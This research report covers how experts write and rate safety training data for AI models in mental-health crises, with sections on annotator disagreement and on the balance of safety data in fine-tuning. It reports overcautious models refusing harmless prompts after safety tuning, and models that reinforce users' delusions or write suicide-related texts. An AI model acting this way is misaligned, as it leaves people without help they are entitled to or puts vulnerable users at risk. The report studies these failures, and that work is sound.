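OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. None of these changes would improve the model's answer to a fixed test question, but they could have affected the estimates for real use.

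The addendum gives scores for subjects on which OpenAI reports no clinical input, which allows a rough check on the model itself. Unsafe responses fell from 21.5% to 9% on prompts about exploitative sexual content (a 58% drop) and from 19.5% to 11% on requests for self-harm instructions (44%). Something in the update evidently improved safety in general. That improvement may explain much of the progress on self-harm, but it can't easily explain the jumps from 27% to 92% and from 50% to 97%. Work aimed at those areas almost certainly mattered, but it included the taxonomies and whatever other training data OpenAI used, as well as anything the clinicians wrote.

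OpenAI could separate these effects by training one copy of the model on clinicians' responses and another on responses that a model wrote from the same taxonomy, then asking clinicians who had written neither set to rate both models' answers without knowing which was which. Its published comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways.

### Transluce's test of 77 model variants

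On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much broader evaluation. It covered 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Testing every model with the same simulated users allows a controlled comparison, which real conversations can't provide.

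Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, without using OpenAI's taxonomies as the standard. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the list. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with the companies, along with the transcripts and the judges' results, so outsiders can check the scoring.

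The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support more often.

This is good evidence that models have improved, and that OpenAI's results were not just a product of its own definitions. Transluce made the comparison through the interface that software developers use, so hotline banners in the ChatGPT app can't account for the difference. But models from several companies improved, so OpenAI's clinicians can't be the whole explanation. The old models could no longer be tested in the consumer apps, where extra safeguards may have made them behave differently. The newer model with the highest rate still reinforces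 delusions or mania in more than a third of these deliberately difficult conversations.

Many of the remaining failures begin with a practical request. A user asks for a story about a suicide, with details that suggest it is their own, or for help with farewell notes to their family, and the model complies. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response, in which the model urges the user to seek support and then writes the requested text. Older models were more likely to write it without expressing concern.

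A model can easily learn to imitate a sympathetic opening and a crisis line number because they barely change from one demonstration to the next. Recognising when a request for a short story is also a warning sign takes judgement, and the model isn't trained to do this if every user in the demonstrations states their distress openly.

Models can also fail at the easy part, which is referring users to resources. Research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't make these referrals. This is compatible with Transluce's finding, since referrals can become more common and still be missing from many conversations.

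### Later statements from developers

Developers now routinely mention experts when they discuss mental health, but they say little about who writes the training data. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts to guide how the company trains and evaluates its model Claude. When Axios asked about Transluce's results, Anthropic referred to "expert-informed training", and Google to a research-backed approach. Either description could apply whether psychiatrists wrote thousands of responses or attended a few meetings.

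OpenAI's next large project with clinicians was an open benchmark, presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) and developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Besides emergencies, it covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else, which OpenAI says most earlier evaluations had neglected. Writing a test may be an efficient use of a psychiatrist's time, since a developer can run it on every new model. However, the developer still needs a source of better responses to train a model that fails.

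### Knowledge that experts leave out

Suppose a developer does ask a psychiatrist for an ideal response, and that this invented prompt is the one she gets:

> Can you help me write a note for my sister about looking after my dog? She's taking him on Friday. I've finally got all my paperwork in order and I feel calmer than I have in months.

She might begin by saying that it's good to hear from him, and that people who put their affairs in order and suddenly feel calm after a bad time are sometimes thinking about ending their lives. Then she would ask directly whether he is, and leave the note about the dog until he has answered.

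The response is good, but most of the skill went into reading the prompt. Giving away a pet, settling paperwork and feeling suddenly calm are warning signs of suicide, and they are more worrying together. The clinician may have noticed this immediately and seen no need to write it down. A model trained on the prompt and response has to infer which details mattered. It might learn to ask about suicide whenever someone mentions a dog and a sister, or learn only the gentle tone.

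People who know a subject well skip steps that seem obvious to them, which education researchers call an expert blind spot. Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Creative Quality Alignment* that this weakens training data that experts write alone, because the result is closer to a polished conclusion than to the reasoning behind it. They propose that a questioner interview the expert and ask about skipped steps. The questioner also decides when to stop, because the expert would stop as soon as the answer seemed obvious. An hour of conversation produces about 10 to 20 training examples.

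Zou and Xu tried this with fiction, so their results bear only indirectly on safety. They fine-tuned a small 7-billion-parameter model on about 100 of these examples and measured how sensitive its predictions were to what an author intends, how readers will react and how people behave in real life. Sensitivity rose by half a standard deviation across 20 literary items (p=0.041) but did not change significantly on a set of factual items.

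This result only weakly supports interviewing. The p-value is from a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. More importantly, Zou and Xu compared the model before and after training. To show that the questioner's work made a difference, they would have needed a second model trained on what the same experts wrote alone.

The argument is more convincing than the experiment, and it suggests some simple changes to how clinicians work. A colleague could ask the psychiatrist what she noticed and add her answer to the training text as reasoning before the response. She could also write a contrasting example in which the user is moving abroad on Friday, feels calm because the visa has arrived, and gets help with the note. The pair would teach the model not to base its response on the dog.

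Zou and Xu found that annotations in the public datasets they examined mostly concerned fluency and logical consistency. There was little about how a reader would react and even less about how people really behave, such as how a survivor of domestic abuse would act in public. This observation also applies to crisis responses. Clinicians have a great deal of this knowledge, but a form that asks only for an ideal response gives them nowhere to record it.

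### A proposal to pay for written moral reasoning

Some people want developers to buy much more expert writing, and on broader questions. In November 2026, testingthewaters, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, posted *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*. It proposed paying scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write in detail how they would approach hard cases. They would also hold long conversations in which the assistant's part is played from different ethical positions. The collection would need to be perhaps 2 gigabytes or more, with some of it held back as a test. The contributor argues that developers already pay professionals for data on using PowerPoint, and that model-written documents are less varied and easy to recognise.

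Cost is not a decisive objection. Two gigabytes is about 330 million English words. Scholars writing 500 careful words an hour would need about 670,000 hours, or about 330 people working full time for a year. At the $45 an hour that Mercor advertised for copywriting, this would cost about $30 million, though scholars would probably expect more. Recording speech would be much quicker, since 37,000 hours of conversation at 150 words a minute would be enough. It might be harder to find enough people who can do the work well than to pay them.

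Solaiman and Dennison's results with 80 answers give some reason to expect well-written answers to help, though Meta's model soon wrote answers as good as its average annotator's. A moral philosopher or rabbi might write better answers than that annotator, but nobody has shown how much their answers would improve a current model, and testingthewaters reports no experiment.

The harder problem is what a model should learn from people who disagree. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards the mix of answers in its data. If a share $w_k$ of the answers to a prompt $x$ comes from tradition $k$, the ideal result of that training is

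$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

where $p_k$ describes how writers in that tradition answer. A model trained this way might reason like a Kantian in one conversation and a utilitarian in the next, in proportions set by how many of each the developer hired. Labelling every example with its tradition would let the model keep them apart, but the developer would then have to choose which one answers by default. This matters less if the aim is for the model to lay out several views and let the user weigh them. It matters a great deal when someone asks for help with a farewell note, because the model has to do one thing or another.

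The expert blind spot is also a problem for the proposal. Asking for detailed reasoning should help, but a scholar writing alone will still leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, even when paid by the hour. Conversations should help more if the other person presses for reasons. testingthewaters could test the idea cheaply before anyone collects 2 gigabytes. A hundred hard cases, answered once by scholars working alone and once by scholars with a questioner, would be enough to train two small models and compare them with a third trained on model-written answers.

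## When annotators disagree about what is safe

Annotators may answer a hard case differently because they hold different moral views, as a Kantian and a utilitarian do. They also disagree when they work from the same policy, and psychiatrists disagree with other psychiatrists. How a developer should respond depends on the cause of the disagreement.

### Three causes and their remedies

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. The Apple and Harvard team studied DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that more than a hundred people rated for safety.

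Some annotators misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply, but marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Clearer instructions, training and checks should fix this.

Other raters understood the job but found a gap in the policy. When a chatbot changed the subject after a user said something objectionable, these raters called the reply unsafe because it didn't challenge the remark. The dataset's safety experts called such replies safe. The policy was unclear about whether changing the subject is enough, so it needs rewriting. Training annotators further on the old wording would only teach them to guess what the experts prefer.

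*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of a difference in values. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. The unsafe share was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters. Training annotators would not resolve this disagreement, because neither group is mistaken, so the developer has to decide whose judgement counts.

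The last two causes are hard to tell apart, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. In another DICES conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talks kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. The researchers count this as a difference in values, but it is also another case of changing the subject. Any rule that settles whether such a reply is safe will side with one group of raters over the other.

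### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. This share can be high even when the raters' judgments have little in common. Suppose two raters each call 70% of responses acceptable, and their labels match on 75% of responses. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "acceptable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "unacceptable" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58% of responses by chance.

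Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.40$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of responses they called desirable. It would give a kappa of 0.31 to 0.45 if each clinician had called 70% of responses desirable, but 0.42 to 0.54 if each had called half of them desirable.

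Kappa can be misleading too. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared two experts' judgements of whether counselling responses were harmful with a language model's. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 64% to 80%, which happens when most items are put in one category. A low kappa may therefore reflect a lopsided sample as well as poor judgement, so a team should report both measures and the share of items in each category.

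Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. People read it on the same scale as kappa, though they don't agree on what value is high enough.

### What DICES found about demographic groups

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to tell a minority view from a mistake. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States for *DICES Dataset*, aiming for equal numbers across three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups, and had them all rate the same 350 conversations. The conversations were up to five turns long and came from people who had tried to provoke Google's LaMDA into unsafe replies.

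Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 called just over 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest. In a companion set, 60 to 70 raters from India and the United States judged each of 990 conversations.

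An in-house safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five other experts checked the label. These labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them, nearly always because the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts also write the rating guidelines, so the gap shows how far ordinary people's judgements are from those of the policy's authors, but not which group is right.

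Homan and colleagues analysed both sets together. Race and gender each predicted little when the other traits were held constant, but combinations of the two predicted more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity, but there were only ten of them. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. The paper is also inconsistent about age. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to its results section, but younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones according to its discussion.

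Homan and colleagues also removed unreliable raters, and one warning sign was disagreeing with others unusually often. They inspected each case by hand before removing anyone, but this screening may still have removed some of the disagreement they wanted to study.

Another analysis, *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), suggests that demographic groups are a poor guide to individuals. It divides the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.26 for White men, who strongly favoured "safe", and 0.54 for Asian women. Each group had only nine people, and the result for Asian women was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Alpha within the groups was never much above 0.2, so members disagreed a great deal even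 in the groups that agreed most.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, many of them chosen because they were borderline. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

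The lynching example is consistent with this finding, because a trait that matters very little on average can still matter a great deal in the few conversations that touch on it. But the finding suggests that a developer can't get a good range of opinion just by filling demographic quotas, and that it should choose raters partly for their experience of the subject.

### Annotator Policy Models

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. In May 2026, Oesterling and colleagues proposed Annotator Policy Models, a way to infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone.

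To build a vocabulary, the team first had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and responses. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped related terms, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" under "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. Software then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average.

Next, they fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives each concept a weight:

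$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Big), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $b$ is a starting value, usually negative, that makes "safe" the default. Because no weight can be negative, a concept can only make a text look less safe. The other version learns a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text names a drug *and* gives a dose" (an invented example). All the models use the same concepts, so comparing two annotators only requires listing the rules that one has and the other lacks.

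To test accuracy, the researchers used five language models as annotators, which disagreed with one another on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails examples. The weighted models correctly predicted 73% to 82% of labels on new examples about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 79% on WildGuardMix. The paper's headline figure of over 80% therefore holds for only some annotators. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists flagged only about 50% to 60% of the responses that the annotator had labeled unsafe.

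The researchers also planted a difference to see if the method would find it. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The fitted models correctly showed rules about drugs in the first run and weapons in the second.

The team also ran a harder test of whether the rules describe what drives the annotator or only happen to match the labels. They took texts that an annotator had called unsafe, had GPT-4o edit out the features the fitted model relied on, and asked the annotator to label them again. If the rules were right, the labels should change. The fitted model and the annotator agreed on most of the edited texts, but some edits were poor and only added a note that the description was fictional.

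The annotators in these tests were language models, so the tests can't show how well the method captures a person's reasons. For DICES, which has human raters, the team made a new list of concepts that included chatbot behaviour, such as changing the subject. By comparing each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels, the team found the raters who judged the user and those who objected to changes of subject. A third group objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the policy also left unclear.

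A policy team could act on these findings. But the analysis covers 123 raters, so it seems to include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Ordinary quality control may already have caught some of the mistakes.

The rules can also pick out a disagreement without explaining it. College-educated raters tended to call it unsafe when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. The rule that picked out this conversation refers to coordinated misinformation and to the chatbot refusing a request, rather than to tea or medical advice. A person still has to read the conversations and decide which of the three causes applies.

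### What majority voting discards

Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote. In the lynching conversation, 61 of 104 annotators voted "unsafe", so the conversation gets the same label it would have if all 104 had. The label doesn't show that 35 people disagreed, or who they were.

With fewer raters, the label also depends on which raters are chosen. A majority of three people drawn at random from the whole DICES pool would choose "unsafe" about 63% of the time. If all three were White, the figure would be about 29%, and if all three were Black, about 79%.

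Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules covering conversations that they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about these objections.

One alternative is to keep the votes. If a share $q$ of raters called a text unsafe, a developer can train a classifier to output a probability $p$ by minimising

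$$-\big[q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big]$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A majority label sets $q$ to 1 for the lynching conversation and teaches the classifier to be certain. The actual votes set it to 0.59. The developer then has to choose a cutoff, and might reasonably choose a lower one for suicide than for rude jokes. This doesn't remove the decision about whose view counts, but it does make the decision visible.

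A developer can also send contested items to the policy team, or use jury learning, which predicts how each annotator would vote and lets the developer choose whose predicted votes count. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. Their rules can only mark more texts as unsafe, so each addition would make the policy stricter. A group that thought the majority was too cautious could not express that view through these rules, and over-refusal would probably get worse.

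### How often clinicians agree

Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. Several studies measured agreement among people with clinical training. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) had three raters grade the suicide risk in written posts, and *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate chatbots' emotional support. Two studies looked at safety more directly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reported the three-psychiatrist experiment mentioned in the previous section.

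| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Flag* | Level of suicide risk in a post | Weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Whether a chatbot noticed and handled suicide risk | Alpha 0.77 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | How far a reply soothes, reframes or endorses | Weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of a reply on eight scales | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

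The statistics aren't strictly comparable. Weighted kappa, for example, gives partial credit for near misses, while the intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. But a range this wide still needs explaining, and agreement seems to depend a lot on the question raters were asked.

Bentley and colleagues gave six clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The clinicians trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Three of them rated each conversation, and all three agreed on 75% of the judgements. All six clinicians worked for the same company, which may have increased their agreement.

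Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models on five-point scales for broader qualities such as empathy and correctness, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply set proper boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this scale and later explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

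The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, which further discussion couldn't reconcile. Even if they're right, the psychiatrists could still agree on labels if the policy were clearer. A developer could write a rule that every reply about mental health must mention that it comes from an AI, or a rule that this is optional, and both psychiatrists could apply either one accurately. Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the policy is ambiguous and the psychiatrists' values differ.

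Two other claims in the paper are weaker than they sound. In Jafari and colleagues' own figures, the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations than about suicide and self-harm, which the paper emphasises as the most disputed subject. The gap between suicide and ADHD, the least disputed subject, was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues also argue that the strictest psychiatrist consistently saw more danger, citing scores near 5 for potential harm. But they describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean this psychiatrist saw less danger than the others. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often each psychiatrist would have disagreed with themselves.

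### Written responses rarely get a second opinion

All of these measurements concern ratings, where several people judge the same text. But when writing demonstrations, two psychiatrists who agree completely about the man giving away his dog would still write different replies, so simply comparing their wording would wrongly suggest that they disagree.

The opposite problem is more serious: real disagreements can go unnoticed. Usually one person writes a response and another checks whether it is acceptable. That is a much easier test to pass than whether the reviewer would have given the same answer. Suppose the two psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries each wrote 500 demonstrations. One would include reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and the other mostly wouldn't. If the policy didn't mention reminders, a reviewer could fairly approve all 1,000, and the model would learn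 a mixture of the two habits.

Even labels can lack a second opinion. *Beyond the Flag* reports excellent agreement on 20 posts, but also that the other 496 labels in its collection came from one clinician. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, including what a safe response should contain. A second clinician reviewed each one, but mainly to check that the teenager's age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic.

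A developer could measure this disagreement by giving 5% of prompts to two writers who don't see each other's work. For a collection of 5,000 demonstrations, that means only 250 extra responses. A third person would then record whether each response complies, refuses, asks a question or refers the user to someone. Because these decisions are labels, kappa can be used to measure how well the writers agree. The policy team could then discuss the cases where the two writers made different decisions.

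### One house policy or several perspectives

One argument for a single house policy is that a model has to give each user one answer. With one policy, annotators know what to write, reviewers know what to check, users get consistent treatment, and someone is responsible for the result. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging experts' scores because the average may match nobody's considered view. This is a good argument, but it supports choosing one coherent policy at least as well as keeping several.

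Annotators who agree under a house policy may only be obeying it. Jafari and colleagues avoided longer annotator training because they wanted independent opinions. A developer buying demonstrations, however, usually wants writers to follow the policy. A mistake in the policy then affects every example, and the people best placed to notice it have learned not to object. Entry tests like Meta's add to this risk by screening out dissenters.

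One reason to include several perspectives is that any policy on a contested question leaves some people worse off. A strict rule about reminding users that they are talking to an AI might protect someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot but put off someone who has no other help. Psychiatrists are also only one of the groups with relevant knowledge, alongside patients, carers and crisis workers. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical approach before they start rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its callers.

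This is harder for a general chatbot, which, as the researchers concede, can't know whether the next user is curious or desperate. Li and colleagues found that models predicted people's harm ratings better when adapted to the individual. But adapting answers to the user is risky for information on self-harm, because someone who is unusually relaxed about it may be exactly the person who shouldn't receive it. It makes more sense for swearing or dark humour, where the user bears most of the consequences of a bad choice.

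For most safety demonstrations, then, it is better for annotators to follow one policy when writing responses, and different perspectives are most useful while people are drafting and revising that policy. This only works if annotators can still tell the drafters when they disagree. In the dispute over reminders, the developer could pick a rule, ask both psychiatrists to follow it, and give the one who thinks it is wrong a comment box to explain why.

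## Fine-tuning on safety demonstrations: how much data and in what balance

Once annotators have written responses under an agreed rule, the developer mixes them with a much larger set of ordinary examples, such as requests for recipes and summaries, and fine-tunes the model on both. A model trained only on refusals soon refuses almost everything. The mix needs enough safety examples that the model does not help burglars, but not so many that it refuses to help people who have lost their own keys.

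### The loss for a mixed dataset

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a study from Huawei, give the training objective in its usual form:

$$L(\theta) = -E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad D = D_{general} \cup D_{safe}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the demonstrated response, which has $n$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. $E$ is an average over examples from $D$, which contains both general and safety examples. The formula treats both kinds of example in the same way.

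Some teams make the balance between refusals and harmless examples adjustable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the loss on refusals by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and the loss on harmless examples by $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 1$ the model trains on refusals alone.

The training loss usually covers only the response. The model reads the prompt but is not trained to predict it, because in use the prompt comes from someone else. Many prompts in safety data are requests for help with crimes, and including them in the loss would train the model to write such requests. A long document pasted into the prompt could also contribute more to the loss than the short answer that follows it.

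Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away, and the demonstrated response is "Ring her first." The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability before training | $-\ln p$ | Probability after training | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| her | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| first | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
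| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 6.03 | | 2.29 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the chance that the model produces the whole response, which rises from 0.24% to about 10%.

The first word accounts for almost two-thirds of the original loss. Before training, the model would probably have begun with something like "Check the windows" and gone on to give instructions. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the first token largely determines whether a reply is safe, and they analyse only that token. The opening words of safety demonstrations, which in many collections are "I'm sorry", therefore have an outsized effect.

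### Examples and tokens

A developer who adds 600 safety examples to 20,000 general ones has a mixture that is 2.9% safety data by number of examples. The share of tokens may be quite different. If the general responses average 150 tokens and the safety responses are refusals of 50 tokens, safety data make up 1% of the response tokens:

$$\frac{600 \times 50}{600 \times 50 + 20{,}000 \times 150} \approx 0.01$$

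If the safety responses are careful answers of 300 tokens, they make up 5.7% of the response tokens. The training software determines whether this figure or the 3% share of examples matters. Some programs average the loss over all the response tokens in a batch, so long answers count for more, while others average within each response first, so every example counts equally. Another team that copied only the 3% could therefore get a rather different model.

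In batches of 128 examples, each update would include only about four safety examples on average. Small amounts of safety data probably work so well partly because the safety examples mostly train the model towards the same few opening words, while the other examples train it towards many different responses.

### A few hundred examples in 2023

The 3% figure comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon, with 7 billion. All three models are now long out of date. The general training data were 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with model-written responses. To these they added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

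The researchers took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic collection in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals. The examples are human-annotated only in the sense that the researchers then reviewed the responses by hand.

Without safety data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The 3% in the paper's abstract lies between two of the mixtures tested, in which safety examples made up 2.4% (500 examples) and 4.8% (1,000 examples) of the data.

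The team used several measures of harm, each with weaknesses. One was OpenAI's moderation tool, but the models it scored had been trained on an OpenAI model's answers, a bias the researchers acknowledge. They also trained their own model to predict human harmfulness ratings, but its training data included only hostile questions, and it rated some ordinary answers as harmful. Retraining it with 2,000 helpful examples fixed this, and the safety results still held. Two of the researchers also compared responses without knowing which model had written them, and again found those from the safety-tuned models safer.

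Adding safety data hardly changed general ability. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, LLaMA won 30% of the time with no safety data and 33% with 2,000 safety examples.

The safety examples also made the model overcautious about harmless requests that look harmful. Bianchi and colleagues tested it on 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test suite that includes questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" When trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mixture, the model responded to more than half of the 50 prompts with exaggerated caution. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few harmless prompts of this kind. They did not test more than 2,000 safety examples or establish whether a larger model would need more.

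The form of the prompts mattered too. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed harmful instructions, such as an order to write a guide to breaking in, more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Even the model with no safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to.

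### Llama 2's test with a million examples

Touvron and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment for Llama 2. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of Meta's roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety examples made up about 10% of the training mixture when all of them were used, and 2.7%, close to Bianchi and colleagues' figure, when a quarter were used.

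Annotators can't have written most of these examples, because Meta had only 27,540 annotator-written demonstrations across all subjects. The paper places the experiment in the reinforcement learning stage but also describes fine-tuning the pretrained model for two passes over the data. The team may have used responses from its preference data. The experiment is still good evidence about the amount of safety data, but it can't show how many human-written answers a developer needs.

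Meta's own reward models scored the results. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the worst responses became rarer, while average helpfulness stayed about the same. The researchers thought helpfulness held steady because they already had plenty of helpfulness data.

An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss over-refusal, so the team also counted false refusals. On the helpfulness test set, these rose from one case to eight, or about 0.05% of prompts. The team also tested 210 borderline prompts designed to provoke false refusals, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet. On these, the rate ranged from 15% to 27%, a difference of about 25 prompts.

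The change is gradual in the published examples. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model trained on 1% or 10% of the safety data wrote insults and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25% it declined and then offered milder jokes, and with 50% it only gave advice about humour. No version correctly answered a question about what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. With little safety data the model described a spicy Asian dish, and with all of it the model warned against sexual activity with a pan.

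### Newer models

The same trade-off appears in newer models, sometimes in a more extreme form. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of harmful political requests. Unsafe responses on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct fully refused 40% of harmless XSTest prompts after ordinary safety fine-tuning. A method meant to teach broader safety principles reduced this to 27%.

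*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) varied the balance of refusals and helpful examples across several models. When trained on refusals alone, three models refused over 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and two Qwen models did so within 30. Adding helpful examples made refusals somewhat more selective. With the best mixtures, the models refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones, but the best ratio differed from model to model.

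The length of training also mattered. Trained on one 70/30 mixture, the Arabic model ALLaM refused 40% of harmless prompts at an early checkpoint and 20% at a later one, while continuing to refuse more than 92% of harmful prompts. It seems to have learned to refuse first and to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones later. Lu and colleagues saw something similar in a small Qwen model, whose probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. A developer who stopped early to save money might blame the data for over-refusal that more training would have reduced.

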